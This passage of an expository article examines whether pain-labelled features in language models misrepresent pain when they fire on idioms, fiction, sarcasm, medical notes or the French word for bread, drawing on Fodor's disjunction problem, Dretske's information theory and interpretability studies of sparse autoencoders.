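# Misrepresentation and the disjunction problem for pain features in language models

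## Pain-labelled features and the disjunction problem

A pain-labelled feature is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that people, or an automatic labeller, have described as being about pain. Researchers look for such patterns to work out what a model computes between its input and its output. These patterns can occur on much besides descriptions of people in pain, such as a torture scene in a thriller, a complaint that someone's brother is a pain in the neck, a sarcastic remark about paperwork, or a hospital note recording that the patient has no pain.

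Those extra occurrences may be mistakes about pain, or the pattern may never have been about pain alone, in which case nothing has gone wrong. It may also be about pain every time without representing anybody as being in pain. Deciding between these readings requires an account of what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. Philosophers of mind have worked on such accounts for people and animals since the 1970s, and they found early on that the simplest one leaves no room for error. Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty, called the disjunction problem, its best-known form in 1984.

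Whether a language model feels pain is a separate question. A nurse's chart is about pain, and nothing in the chart hurts.

### From text to activations

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a fragment of text. A common short word is usually one token, and a rare or long word is split into several.

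The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer in turn then computes an update for every token, using that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds the update to the token's vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Because the updates draw on earlier words, the vector at "pain" in "my brother is a pain" can differ, after a few layers, from the vector at "pain" in "I woke up with a pain". After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations.

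A single number in one of these vectors rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, therefore started from two hypotheses. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The second is that a network can hold more of these directions than the space has dimensions, because the directions need only be nearly perpendicular to one another. A direction is a fixed set of multipliers, one for each number in the vector. Multiplying each number by its multiplier and adding the results measures how far the activation points in that direction. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that researchers treat, perhaps wrongly, as standing for one thing.

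### Two ways to get a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which engineers train to rewrite the first model's activity as a few active features chosen from a large dictionary. It works in two steps. For an activation vector x, the encoder gives every feature i in the dictionary a strength:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The cut-off at zero leaves most features silent. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the directions dᵢ of the active features, each in proportion to its strength:

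x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights so as to make the following quantity small, on average over a great deal of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term grows when the rebuilt vector is far from the original. The right-hand term grows when many features are active together, and λ sets how much that counts. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. Roughly 65% never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Neither term refers to pain, so if a pain feature appears, it does so because a direction of that sort helped to rebuild activations with few features active.

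A difference of mean activations begins with pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, assembled 200 short sentences, half of them describing pain and half serving as controls, and ran them through 25 openly available models. They averaged the activations for the pain sentences, averaged those for the controls, and subtracted:

v = (mean activation on pain sentences) − (mean activation on controls)

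The controls described fear, anger and disgust, things going badly in the world, bodily sensations that do not hurt, and neutral events. Subtracting them removes what pain sentences have in common with, for example, frightening ones. The researchers also removed from v the directions that accounted for half of the variation among the controls. The position of any new activation along v is a single number. In the natural-language set, that number separated pain from controls with a score of 0.91 to 1.00 on sentences not used to construct v, where the score is the chance that a randomly picked pain sentence ranks higher than a randomly picked control. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, rebuilt the direction for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, and it matched the published one to four decimal places.

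A repeatable procedure identifies a direction but doesn't settle what it represents, and the choice of sentences matters for that. Tagliabue and colleagues use "pain" broadly to include grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure at a task, so they intend their direction to represent more than physical pain. They also acknowledge that contrasting pain sentences with controls can pick up any property that the pain sentences happen to share and the controls lack.

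### How a feature gets its label

To find a direction by difference of means, somebody first sorts sentences into "pain" and "not pain". An autoencoder finds features without these labels, and a person or another language model then labels each feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active and writing down what they seem to have in common.

Templeton and colleagues tested such descriptions on four features that had fairly simple ones. They had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the description for about a thousand activations of each feature. The text fitted well where a feature was strongly active and less well where it was weakly active. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure (trains, ferries, tunnels) was also weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. The researchers mention several possible reasons,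 including that weak activity marks a related idea, that the autoencoder is imperfect, and that their own description was slightly off. The feature may therefore be misrepresenting through-holes as transit infrastructure, or through-holes may have been part of its content all along. Pain-labelled features raise the same question at activations too strong to dismiss as noise.

A feature's weakest activations are hard to interpret, so from here on, a feature "fires" on a stretch of text only when its activation there rises above a stated threshold.

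There is good reason not to rely on the labels. Tagliabue and colleagues searched the labelled autoencoder features of three models and found seven labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort". Only one became active in their tests, and then in just one or two of fifteen comparisons. Clean separation of pain sentences from other sentences is also weaker evidence than it looks. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried the same contrast on static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. The resulting direction still separated pain sentences from everyday statements with scores of 0.82 to 0.88. It did much worse at separating them from intense pleasant experiences (0.66 to 0.71), and the language models scored higher on both contrasts. Still, information about which words occur together is enough to produce much of the separation.

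### Content and misrepresentation

The content of a representation is what it is about, which determines whether it is correct. If the needle of a fuel gauge has the content "the tank is half full", it is correct when the tank is half full and incorrect otherwise. A representation misrepresents when its content does not fit the case at hand. It must therefore have content before it can be wrong. A gauge painted on a garage sign cannot misrepresent how much fuel is in a tank, because it does not represent any tank's fuel level.

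Some of what we call "meaning" cannot be mistaken in this way. Smoke means fire, but if there turns out to be no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this natural meaning and contrasts it with the meaning of a sentence. "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well, and a thought likewise keeps its meaning when it is false. Causal theories of content are meant to explain how this second kind of meaning arises from causes, correlations and the like, without relying on an interpreter who already understands what things mean. The same restriction applies to a feature, so we cannot say that it means pain because a researcher labelled it "pain", since the label only shows how the researcher interprets it.

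The most basic theory of this family is the indicator theory, on which a state means what it carries information about. It simplifies the early work of the philosopher Fred Dretske. In his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), Dretske defined carrying information in terms of probability. A signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and lower without it. (The full definition also allows for what the receiver already knows.) For example, a reading on the fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if, given that reading, there is certain to be some. The definition is appealing because it needs no observer and applies to thermometers, nerve cells and units in a neural network alike.

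Dretske accepted an odd consequence of this definition, which is that no signal can carry the information that there is fuel in an empty tank, because the probability of fuel given the signal would not have been 1. He compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. The definition also allows one signal to carry many pieces of information. For example, a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a circle or a square. To give the signal a single content, Dretske's theory selects the most specific information it carries.

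### The horse and the cow

In Fodor's stock example, a state, H, occurs in someone's head whenever a horse is in plain view. One dark night the person sees a cow across a field, and H occurs. We would naturally say that H means *horse* and that the person has made a mistake.

The indicator theory does not allow H to be wrong here. Given H, the probability that a horse is there is less than 1, since cows on dark nights also produce H, so H does not carry the information that a horse is there. If only horses and cows on dark nights produce H, then "there is a horse, or a cow on a dark night" is the most specific condition that has a probability of 1 given H. By the theory, then, H means *horse or cow on a dark night*, and it was correct because the animal in the field was a cow on a dark night.

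If a zebra in the mist also produces H, the content of H expands to include "or zebra in the mist". Each apparent error widens what the state means, and the wider meaning is true of the case that looked like an error. As Cummins puts it in the chapter *Covariance II*, "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content." Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gives the general argument: if two sorts of situation, S and T, both cause a symbol, the symbol correlates better with "S or T" than with either one. If correlation determines content, the content must be "S or T". Logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction, which gives the problem its name.

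The disjunction problem arises when both As and Bs cause the same state. The problem is to explain why the state means *A*, and is therefore wrong when a B causes it, even though it could just as well mean *A or B* and always be right.

To account for false beliefs, Dretske proposed that content is fixed during learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, correcting the child's mistakes, until some structure in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later points at an airplane and says "bird", the structure still has the content it acquired in the lessons, so the child has misrepresented the airplane.

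Fodor thought this ingenious but hopeless. There is no principled moment at which learning stops and use begins. More seriously, even if no airplane flew over during the lessons, one would have set off the same structure if it had, since we are assuming that airplanes are enough to set it off afterwards. The lessons therefore established a sensitivity to birds or airplanes, and the disjunction problem remains. One could answer that the teacher would have corrected the child, but then the content depends on what the teacher intended, and an intention is itself the kind of contentful state that the theory was supposed to explain.

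A language model fares differently on the two complaints. Its developers do stop adjusting the weights at a known time, so the end of learning is less of a puzzle. But the lessons were never clean. Nobody held back the novels, jokes and idioms until the model had mastered literal pain; they were in the training text together. (Theories that appeal to what training selected a feature to do, and not just to what it was exposed to, are a more careful descendant of Dretske's idea.)

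In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply Fodor's problem to machine learning. They criticize the thesis that large models converge on one shared representation of reality as they improve. The evidence for this thesis is that different models have similar activation patterns. Landau and Keren argue that these similarities cannot explain why an internal state represents one content and not another, or distinguish an accurate representation from an error. The same problem arises for a single feature in a single model.

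### A thousand firings

To illustrate the problem, suppose a researcher sets a threshold for a pain-labelled feature, runs the model over a large mixed body of text, and sorts the feature's first 1,000 firings by hand. The counts below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and measured firing patterns may look quite different.

| Kind of text | Example | Firings | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
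| Literal pain | "My knee has been throbbing since I fell this morning." | 400 | 40% |
| Fiction | "Pain tore through the knight's arm as the blade went in." | 250 | 65% |
| Idiom or metaphor | "My brother is a pain in the neck." | 150 | 80% |
| Sarcasm | "A free upgrade to first class? Oh, the agony." | 50 | 85% |
| Medical text | "Patient denies pain." | 130 | 98% |
| Stray | "Je voudrais du pain." | 20 | 100% |

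Text counts as "literal pain" here if it reports that an actual person is in pain. A chart recording that a patient hurts would count, while the medical row is for text that names pain to rule it out, define it or list it as a side effect. The examples of the knight, the brother and the sarcastic traveller don't count, because the knight is fictional, the brother is annoying and the traveller is delighted. The stray firings share only spelling with the other examples. Some are on *pain*, the French word for bread, and the others are on fragments of words like "paint" that the model has split.

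When the feature fires, the probability that someone is literally in pain is 0.40, so on Dretske's definition the feature does not carry the information that anyone is in pain. The list "literal pain, or fictional pain, or a pain idiom, or sarcasm about pain, or medical talk of pain" covers 980 of the 1,000 firings. Strictly, even 0.98 is too low, because the definition requires a probability of 1. To meet it, the list must also include the French word "pain" (bread) and pieces of the word "paint", and all 1,000 firings then count as correct.

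Suppose we relax the definition so that a feature means whatever best fits its firings, certain or not. Bread and paint might then drop out as noise, but the list of five would still cover 98% of the firings, while literal pain covers 40%. This order doesn't depend on the particular counts, because a list that includes literal pain can never cover fewer firings than literal pain alone, just as "A or B" can never be less probable than "A". Even if 950 of the firings had been literal, the list would have covered more. Collecting a million firings would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't change the order. Raising the threshold wouldn't change it either, unless every non-literal firing fell below the new threshold.

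A stricter measure of fit changes the wording of the disjunction but does not remove it. The present way of scoring is arguably too easy on wide contents, since "text of any kind" covers all 1,000 firings and nobody would accept it as what the feature means. A sensible measure should also count against a content the cases that fall under it but don't make the feature fire. Suppose the body of text contains 3,000 idioms about bodily hurt, and the feature fires on 150 of them. Adding "idioms about hurt" to the content then covers those 150 firings, but also 2,850 cases where the feature doesn't fire, so the addition seems to worsen the fit. But if nearly all of the 150 are idioms with the word "pain" in them, and there are only 160 such idioms, then adding "idioms with the word 'pain'" instead improves the fit. Cummins makes the same move with a cat that once set off someone's dog-representation: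 if the circumstances are described in enough detail, the cat becomes a reliable cause.

The non-literal firings need not all be treated the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists quite different things that can cause a thought of a dog when no dog is present: a fox in bad light, an electrode in the brain, or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" The firing on the French loaf is like the fox case, because one thing is mistaken for another. The firing on the knight's wound is more like the Fido case, where the question brings dogs to mind without causing a mistake.

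There are four proposed answers. The first is that the feature's content is broad enough to include fiction, idiom and the other cases, so those firings are correct. Fodor, who posed the problem, later answered that errors depend on correct cases. On his account, the feature means *pain* if idioms activate it only because literal pain does, and literal pain would still activate it if idioms did not. Teleosemantic theories hold that the feature's content comes from what training selected it to do, and that a firing is an error when it does not fit that content. The fourth answer is that the feature represents pain in both the novel and the medical note without indicating that pain is present, so the absence of pain does not make the firing wrong.

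## What pain-labelled features respond to, and where a mismatch can arise

Choosing among these answers requires knowing what such features respond to in practice. The October 2026 version of Tagliabue and colleagues' study has the fullest measurements, which cover the pain direction they extracted from 25 open models.

### The pain direction and its near misses

The researchers wrote one set of sentences from a rigid template, so that a pain sentence and a control differed by only a word or two, and another version in natural language. They added "I feel:" to the end of each sentence and took the activation at the colon. The direction built from natural sentences scored 0.93 to 1.00 at separating pain from the controls on the sentences used to build it, and did almost as well on new ones. The direction built from templates scored 0.87 to 0.98 on the sentences used to build it. Models with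 2 billion weights did about as well as models with 72 billion.

The researchers define pain so broadly that only twenty of the hundred pain sentences are about bodily pain. If the direction has the content they intended, a sentence about being shut out by one's friends is as literal a case of pain as one about a throbbing knee.

To check whether the direction tracks injury rather than pain, Tagliabue and colleagues wrote sentences that describe an injury but say the person feels nothing. They measured positions along the direction in standard deviations from the average of the main sentence set. Pain sentences averaged about +0.7 to +0.9, depending on the model, and painless injuries about −0.4 to +0.3. In every model, painless injuries scored below pain sentences and above the other controls.

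The painless-injury sentences are the study's closest match to the chart entry "Patient denies pain", but the match is loose because a patient can deny pain without being injured. The in-between result may mean that the direction partly represents injury, or that the model has not fully processed the denial by the colon because it comes late in the sentence. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest the second explanation because averaging over all the tokens moved the painless injuries closer to the other controls. The models' predictions were also mixed. The models tended to continue these sentences with "nothing", but "pain" was still about 50 times as probable as after an ordinary control. Whether the direction "fires" on a painless injury depends on the threshold, because in every model +0.5 would exclude the average case and −0.5 would include it.

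The direction also depends on the choice of controls. The researchers subtracted fearful and angry sentences to build the natural-language pain direction. Its average cosine similarity was only 0.12 with a fear direction and 0.21 with a negative-emotion direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. When the researchers built all the directions against neutral sentences alone, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. None of the control sets consists of idioms. If the controls had included idioms such as "a pain in the neck", the subtraction would probably have removed part of what they share with pain sentences and made the direction respond to them less.

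### A kidney stone and an insult

The word "pain" fits the results from conversations worst. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short conversations, twenty each of 21 types, and recorded the activation just before the model replied. In eleven types the user mistreats or pressures the model, for example with insults or tedious tasks. In five the user is suffering, and in the other five nothing bad happens. Averaged over the models and relative to the whole pool of conversations, mistreatment scored +0.43, neutral conversation −0.35 and the user's suffering −0.60. Gaslighting scored highest of the 21 types, at +0.85. Conversations with a user in physical pain, such as from a migraine or kidney stone, scored lowest, at −1.43, below casual chat.

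If the direction means *somebody is in pain*, it badly misrepresents cases of kidney stones. It may instead concern whoever is about to speak. In the natural sentences, the average for pain fell from +0.84 in the first person to −0.07 in the third. Rewriting insults so that users aimed them at themselves ("I'm an idiot") roughly halved the direction's rise above the neutral conversations. Swapping the roles, so that the assistant delivered the abuse and the user was about to answer, left the average high, at +0.46. Telling the model that it was a nurse, a talking dog or a teapot made little difference, but presenting the lines as dialogue from a book considerably shrank the gap between harm and suffering.

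Tagliabue and colleagues think these results are consistent with a direction tied to the reply position but don't establish one. The wording of the conversations explains some of the pattern, because the user's physical pain also ranked between 16th and 21st when they repeated the analysis with static word vectors. A low value on "I have a kidney stone" is a miss if the direction's content is *somebody is in pain*, but correct if the content is *the next speaker is being hurt*.

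The direction's effects on output do not settle its content either. The template-based direction raises the probability of words such as "burning" and "excruciating" when multiplied directly by the matrix that produces the model's predictions. The researchers also tried steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model writes, as the models continued bland sentences that ended in "I feel:", such as one about putting something in a drawer. The continuations did not use words for burns and aches. In 23 of 25 models, they were much like those the natural-language direction produced, about being worthless, lost or overwhelmed. Someone labelling the direction from the words it favours would therefore choose "physical pain", but from the steered text they would choose something closer to "despair".

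### Features that stay silent on pain

Before turning to directions, Tagliabue and colleagues looked for pain-related features among the labelled autoencoder features of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 2B. They made fifteen comparisons between groups of sentences, such as all pain against all controls, or physical pain against bodily sensations that do not hurt. They ranked features by the difference in activation in each comparison and kept those that were in the top 50 in at least three.

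That left 110 features, and none reliably tracked pain. Most tracked something related: general negativity, injury, escape, recovery, or a user expressing a feeling. Only one of the seven features whose labels did mention pain had become active at all, and none became active when the researchers put "I am a human in pain" in front of the pain sentences. A pain-labelled feature can therefore be inactive when the text is plainly about pain, as well as active when it is not.

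All three models completed all twenty physical-pain sentences with "Pain", so the information was available somewhere in the network, but the features with promising labels did not carry it. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that pain may be spread over features with other labels, that it may lie along a direction the autoencoder fails to isolate, or that these models may have no distinct representation of pain and assemble their answers from other things. Their later success with a difference of means is some evidence against the last possibility. The survey was preliminary and covered only two layers in each of the larger models, so it is weak evidence about pain-labelled features in general.

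### What the public dashboards show

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can search for "pain" among a very large number of autoencoder features. Each feature has a page with a label, usually written by a language model, and a list of the output tokens that the feature directly makes more likely. Researchers routinely consult this list along with the text that activates the feature most strongly, as Goel, Kauvar and Turner described in a May 2026 article for Anthropic. The list is computed by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's final matrix, ignoring any layers in between. The last column below gives the share of tokens on which the feature is active, however weakly.

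| Neuronpedia page | Label | Among the most promoted tokens | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | references to various types and experiences of pain | pain, painful, dolor, douleur | 0.049% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 15 | terms related to pain and its various aspects or symptoms | pain, painful, douleur, Schmerz | 0.225% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 0 | pain | ful, fulness, fully | 0.402% |
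| GPT-2 Small, layer 1 | words related to physical pain | pain, killers, staking, agony | 0.012% |
| Gemma 2B instruct, layer 12 | the feeling or concept of pain and emotional experiences | feel, feeling, felt | 0.108% |
| Gemma 2B, layer 6 | words related to physical or emotional pain and injury | stockholm, wien, frankfurt, eiffel | 0.090% |

The features in the top two rows promote words for pain in several languages, which suggests that they are not tied to the English spelling. The layer 0 feature of the same model has the plainest label but seems to do something different. It makes "pain" and "painful" less likely and "ful" more likely, which would help complete the word "painful" after "pain". The GPT-2 feature likewise promotes "killers" and "staking", the second halves of "painkillers" and "painstaking".

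Another Neuronpedia page has the closest example to the idioms. One of its labels is "words describing physical discomfort or pain". The feature promotes the token "sore" most, but it also promotes "ness", "throats", "loser" and "losers". Promoting "loser" helps prediction only where "sore" is figurative, so this feature probably responds to the word "sore" in both its literal and figurative senses.

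Odd-looking promoted tokens aren't enough reason to dismiss a feature. The European place names in the last row of the table may appear only because the direct calculation works badly for a feature in an early layer, since all the later layers can still transform its signal. We can't tell from the promoted tokens on that page whether the label fairly describes the texts that activate the feature.

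The dashboards for the Gemma 2 2B features at layers 6 and 15 use 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. The layer 6 feature is active on 0.049% of these tokens, or roughly 2,300, and the layer 15 feature on about 10,600. The few dozen strongest activations are enough to produce a label, which is then applied to thousands of weaker ones that nobody has described. The layer 0 feature labelled "pain" is active on one token in 250. The word "pain" is much less common than that in general text, so most of that feature's activations must be on other tokens.

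The same feature can also receive different labels. For one feature of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia lists "physical or emotional pain and suffering" from one language model and only "emotional pain and suffering" from another. For a second, it lists both "mentions of physical and emotional pain" and "references to pain and its treatment". A feature of Llama 3.1 8B has three labels there, concerning discomfort from exercise, problems of posture and ergonomics, and bodily comfort in general. The choice of label affects what counts as an error. If the second feature fired on an advertisement for ibuprofen, the firing would be correct under "references to pain and its treatment" but doubtful under "mentions of physical and emotional pain".

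No published study appears to have run a pain-labelled feature on idioms, sarcasm and medical text and reported how often it fires on each. A related paper, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), tested whether autoencoder features distinguish the several meanings of one word. Autoencoders with a better balance of accuracy and sparsity were not necessarily better at this. The language model's deeper layers and its attention components (the parts that bring in information from earlier words) helped to tell the meanings apart. If "pain" behaves like other words in this respect, features from early layers should fire on the French loaf and the annoying brother more readily than features from late layers. The spelling-like features at layers 0 and 1 fit that expectation, but this evidence comes from only a handful of dashboards and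 does not test it.

### When the label is wrong

Suppose a feature labelled "pain" fires on "Je voudrais du pain" (French for "I would like some bread"). The simplest explanation is that the feature represents the letters p-a-i-n rather than pain. In that case the label is wrong, but neither the feature nor the model misrepresents anything. A spelling feature like this is easy to mislabel because its strongest activations might all be on sentences about aches.

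A label can also be true of a feature without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had given only 235 different labels. Of these features, 82.1% shared a label with at least one other. The experts had labelled 101 features across 18 layers "plural nouns", though some of their notes recorded differences that the label left out, such as one feature being active in algebra and another in scientific writing. On average, knowing a feature's label still left as much uncertainty about which feature it was as a choice among about seven.

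The usual check on a label, in which a language model reads the label and a passage and predicts whether the feature will fire, does not catch this. McCann points out that two features with the same label that fire on the same test passages must get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. His figures come from two small models and mostly concern grammar, so they don't show how often different pain features get the same label. But in the dictionary for layer 0 of Pythia 70M, Neuronpedia labels one feature "expressions of pain or injury" and another "terms related to physical discomfort or pain". A reader can't tell from these labels which of the two should fire on a mention of a bruise.

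### When the dictionary has merged or split features

A unit or feature is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers first noticed this in individual neurons, and they introduced sparse autoencoders largely to get rid of it. They hoped that each feature in a large dictionary would be monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing.

The training objective does not guarantee that pain and hospitals get separate features, and sometimes it favours merging them. Suppose the language model represents pain and hospitals with perpendicular directions p and h, each of length 1. A passage about a patient in agony produces the activation p + h. A dictionary with a separate feature for each uses both at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty in the training formula is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A merged feature that points along (p + h)/√2 can rebuild the same activation exactly at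 a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. But when pain appears without a hospital, the merged feature leaves a squared error of at least ½. Merging therefore lowers the overall training loss when pain and hospitals often occur together and rarely occur apart.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove results of this kind for a simplified setting with known, perpendicular concepts. They measure how mixed a feature is as 1 minus its squared cosine similarity with the closest concept, so a pure pain feature scores 0 and the pain-and-hospital feature scores ½. A dictionary's polysemanticity is the average of these scores over all its features. They show that forcing this average down can never improve the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. When the best dictionary is mixed, a pure dictionary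 that reconstructs at least as well has to use more active features. How many more depends on which concepts tend to occur together in the data.

A feature that merges pain and hospitals would fire on "Patient denies pain", and probably also on directions to the hospital car park. The autoencoder would cause the second response by merging two directions that, by assumption, are separate in the model, so the response would not show that the model confuses car parks with pain. For a real model, nobody has the list of true concepts that the measure requires. Mencattini and colleagues tried the common substitutes on autoencoders trained on Gemma and GPT-2, and none clearly met the conditions they had derived for a valid measure.

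Training can also merge two concepts into one feature by accident. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) describe a case with two concepts and two features. One feature fires on both concepts and reconstructs each as an equal mixture of the two, while the other feature never fires. The reconstruction is poor, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone improves it, so training can settle there. In terms of the disjunction problem, the first feature responds to *A or B*, for reasons unrelated to how the language model represents A and B. Tang, Saini and colleagues also found, on artificial data with known true features, that a dictionary can reconstruct the data almost perfectly without recovering any of those features.

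A pain feature can also fail to fire on text about pain. In feature absorption, one feature takes over a special case and a more general feature stops firing on it. For example, a dictionary might have a feature for headaches and another for pain in general, and the general one might not fire on "I have a migraine" even though the model represents the migraine through the headache feature. Something like this could explain why the pain-labelled features in the survey by Tagliabue and colleagues activated so little, though the survey can't show that it does. A dictionary for layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B may contain a split of this sort. One feature there, labelled "references to pain and its physiological impacts" on Neuronpedia, promotes "opioid" along with "pain". Another, labelled "words related to physical pain or discomfort", may cover some of the remaining cases.

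### When the model itself is wrong

It is also possible that the label is right and the dictionary direction is one the model really uses to represent pain, but the model wrongly represents a loaf of bread as pain. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, and it is the hardest of the possibilities to detect from outside.

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between two speakers called John and Steve, John applies Fodor's example of mistaking a cow for a horse to neural networks. ("Interp" is short for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models.) Researchers mostly look for directions that are active when, and only when, horses are involved. If the network sometimes mistakes a cow at night for a horse, its true horse direction will also be active for that cow. To someone relying on correlations, the direction then looks polysemantic, as if it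 represented both horses and cows at night, when it actually represents horses and the network sometimes makes mistakes.

It follows that trying to build purer dictionaries by eliminating polysemanticity amounts to accepting the disjunctive reading in every case. If every feature in an autoencoder had exactly one kind of cause, one feature would respond to horses and another to cows on dark nights. Each would always be correct, so the description would no longer show that the network confuses cows with horses, even though the network would still make that mistake.

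John presents this as a possibility, and the dialogue includes no measured example. Steve also doubts how well it carries over to language models. When a model writes that the earth is flat, we can call that false by our standards, but training rewarded the model for predicting text, and by that standard it may be doing well. Similarly, if a model reads "my brother is a pain in the neck" and predicts the next words correctly, it isn't obvious that it has made a mistake. The dialogue proposes looking at what training optimised the direction to do, which is the teleosemantic approach.

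One of the published replies to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* separates misrepresentation from mismeasurement. If a cat feature also activates on raccoons, the model's cat detector may be wrongly responding to raccoons (misrepresentation), or the detector may be fine and the autoencoder may have found a slightly wrong direction (mismeasurement). The same reply points out that later parts of the network may correct an early detector's errors. An error at layer 6 is not necessarily an error by the model as a whole, because training optimizes the performance of the whole network, not each part separately.

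### Telling them apart

When a pain-labelled feature fires on the French word for bread, the easiest thing to check is the label. One test is to run the feature on "paint" and "pain au chocolat", and then on "agony" and "douleur". If it fires only on the first pair, it follows spelling, and a new label removes the mismatch. The test passages should cover the whole range of activation above the threshold, because the label may fit only the strongest activations. McCann also proposes testing the label against similar features. A judge reads the label and two passages, one that activates only this feature and one that activates only its neighbour, and decides which passage belongs to which feature. A label that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5, which is chance.

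If the label holds up, the problem may lie in the dictionary. Training several more dictionaries, with different sizes and random starting points, would show whether bread and pain keep ending up in the same feature. If the firing appears with only some dictionaries, it is probably an artefact of the dictionary. One could also train a simple classifier directly on the model's activations at the same layer to distinguish French "pain" from English "pain". Failure would suggest that the model itself doesn't distinguish the two at that layer. Success wouldn't establish that it does, because the surrounding French words leave traces in the activations that a classifier can use even if the model doesn't.

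Looking at a model's predictions helps show whether it is wrong. According to another reply to the dialogue, activity in a horse neuron at the sight of a cow is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would show. For a language model, the equivalent predictions are about the next few words. After "Je voudrais du pain, s'il vous plaît, avec du", a model that has understood the request should favour butter or cheese. If it gave unusual weight to painkillers, something would have gone wrong inside it.

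Good predictions do not prove that the feature was right, because the model may have confused bread with pain at layer 6 and recovered by layer 12. Bad predictions show that the model made an error, but some other part of the network may have misread the sentence. To help determine whether the feature was responsible, researchers could remove its activity (a knockout) and see whether "butter" becomes more likely. They could also practise on networks whose mistakes are known beforehand. A reply to the dialogue proposes training small models on noisy signals, with rewards that ensure their internal detectors err in a particular direction. Researchers could then check whether their tools classify those detectors as mistaken or merely as polysemantic.

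## The view that nothing has gone wrong: broader contents

A feature may pass the checks on its label and its dictionary, responding to "agony" and "douleur" as well as "pain" and appearing in several dictionaries, yet still fire on text about an annoying brother, a wounded knight or a patient who denies pain. The simplest answer to the disjunction problem is that these firings are correct because the feature represents something broader than pain.

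### The case from text prediction

Developers train a language model to predict text, so a feature is useful if it makes the right next words more likely. After "She has a pain in the", those words are names of body parts, such as "chest" and "neck". "Neck" is also likely after "He is a pain in the", so a feature that favours body parts helps with both sentences. The knight in the novel will probably wince, groan or faint, much as a real casualty would. A medical note may go on to mention nausea, swelling or tenderness whether the patient reports pain or denies it. Even the sarcastic traveller ("Oh, the agony") might add "How will I ever survive?", since the joke depends on using the words of real suffering. None of these firings obviously makes the model's predictions worse, so none is obviously a mistake by the standard used in training.

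The causes of the firings also support a broader content. In Fodor's example, a horse can stand in front of the person and set off the state H, which makes horses an obvious candidate for what H means. A throbbing knee can't set off a pain feature directly, because a language model receives only text, and a sentence about a real knee is text just like a sentence about the knight's arm. The nearest cause that all the firings share is talk of pain, and true reports have no special status within it.

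That second argument needs a limit, because if the nearest cause always fixed the content, people would only ever think about their own retinas. A dog causes a thought by way of an image on the retina, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem of explaining why the thought is about the dog and not the image. Fodor's answer, as the philosopher Boghossian reports in *Naturalizing Content*, is that the nearby causes don't form a definite set. With the right background beliefs, almost any glimpse or whiff can make someone think of a cow, and Fodor does not allow a basic symbol to mean an open-ended list of alternatives joined by "or".

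Pain talk is similarly open-ended. "I've been on the bathroom floor since four" can report pain without using a word for it. Passages like this share no particular wording, and they belong with "my knee hurts" because they are about pain. Anyone who proposes "pain talk" as the content therefore has to mention pain to say what the content is.

### A list, a general property and a word

A broad content could take any of three forms. The first is a bare list of the five items, from literal pain to medical talk of pain, that covered 98% of the invented sample. Disjunctive contents are acceptable in principle, since "sibling" arguably means *brother or sister*. But according to *Covariance II*, the causes of a genuinely disjunctive concept have equal status. So if the list is the feature's content, the feature's response to idioms does not depend on its response to real pain.

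Another proposed content is a single general property, pain talk, which a passage has if it brings up pain at all, whether to report, invent, deny or joke about it. Automatic labels often describe features this way. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, drew a random sample of 25 features of Gemma 2 2B. Twelve of their labels begin with "references to" or "terms related to", including one about roofs and one about sports injuries. A labeller that sees only text will tend to write labels like these, so their wording is weak evidence about content, though it does show that "talk of X" is an ordinary way to read a feature.

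The last proposal is that the feature stands for the word "pain", which has several established senses, as "bank" and "head" do. The three proposals give different verdicts:

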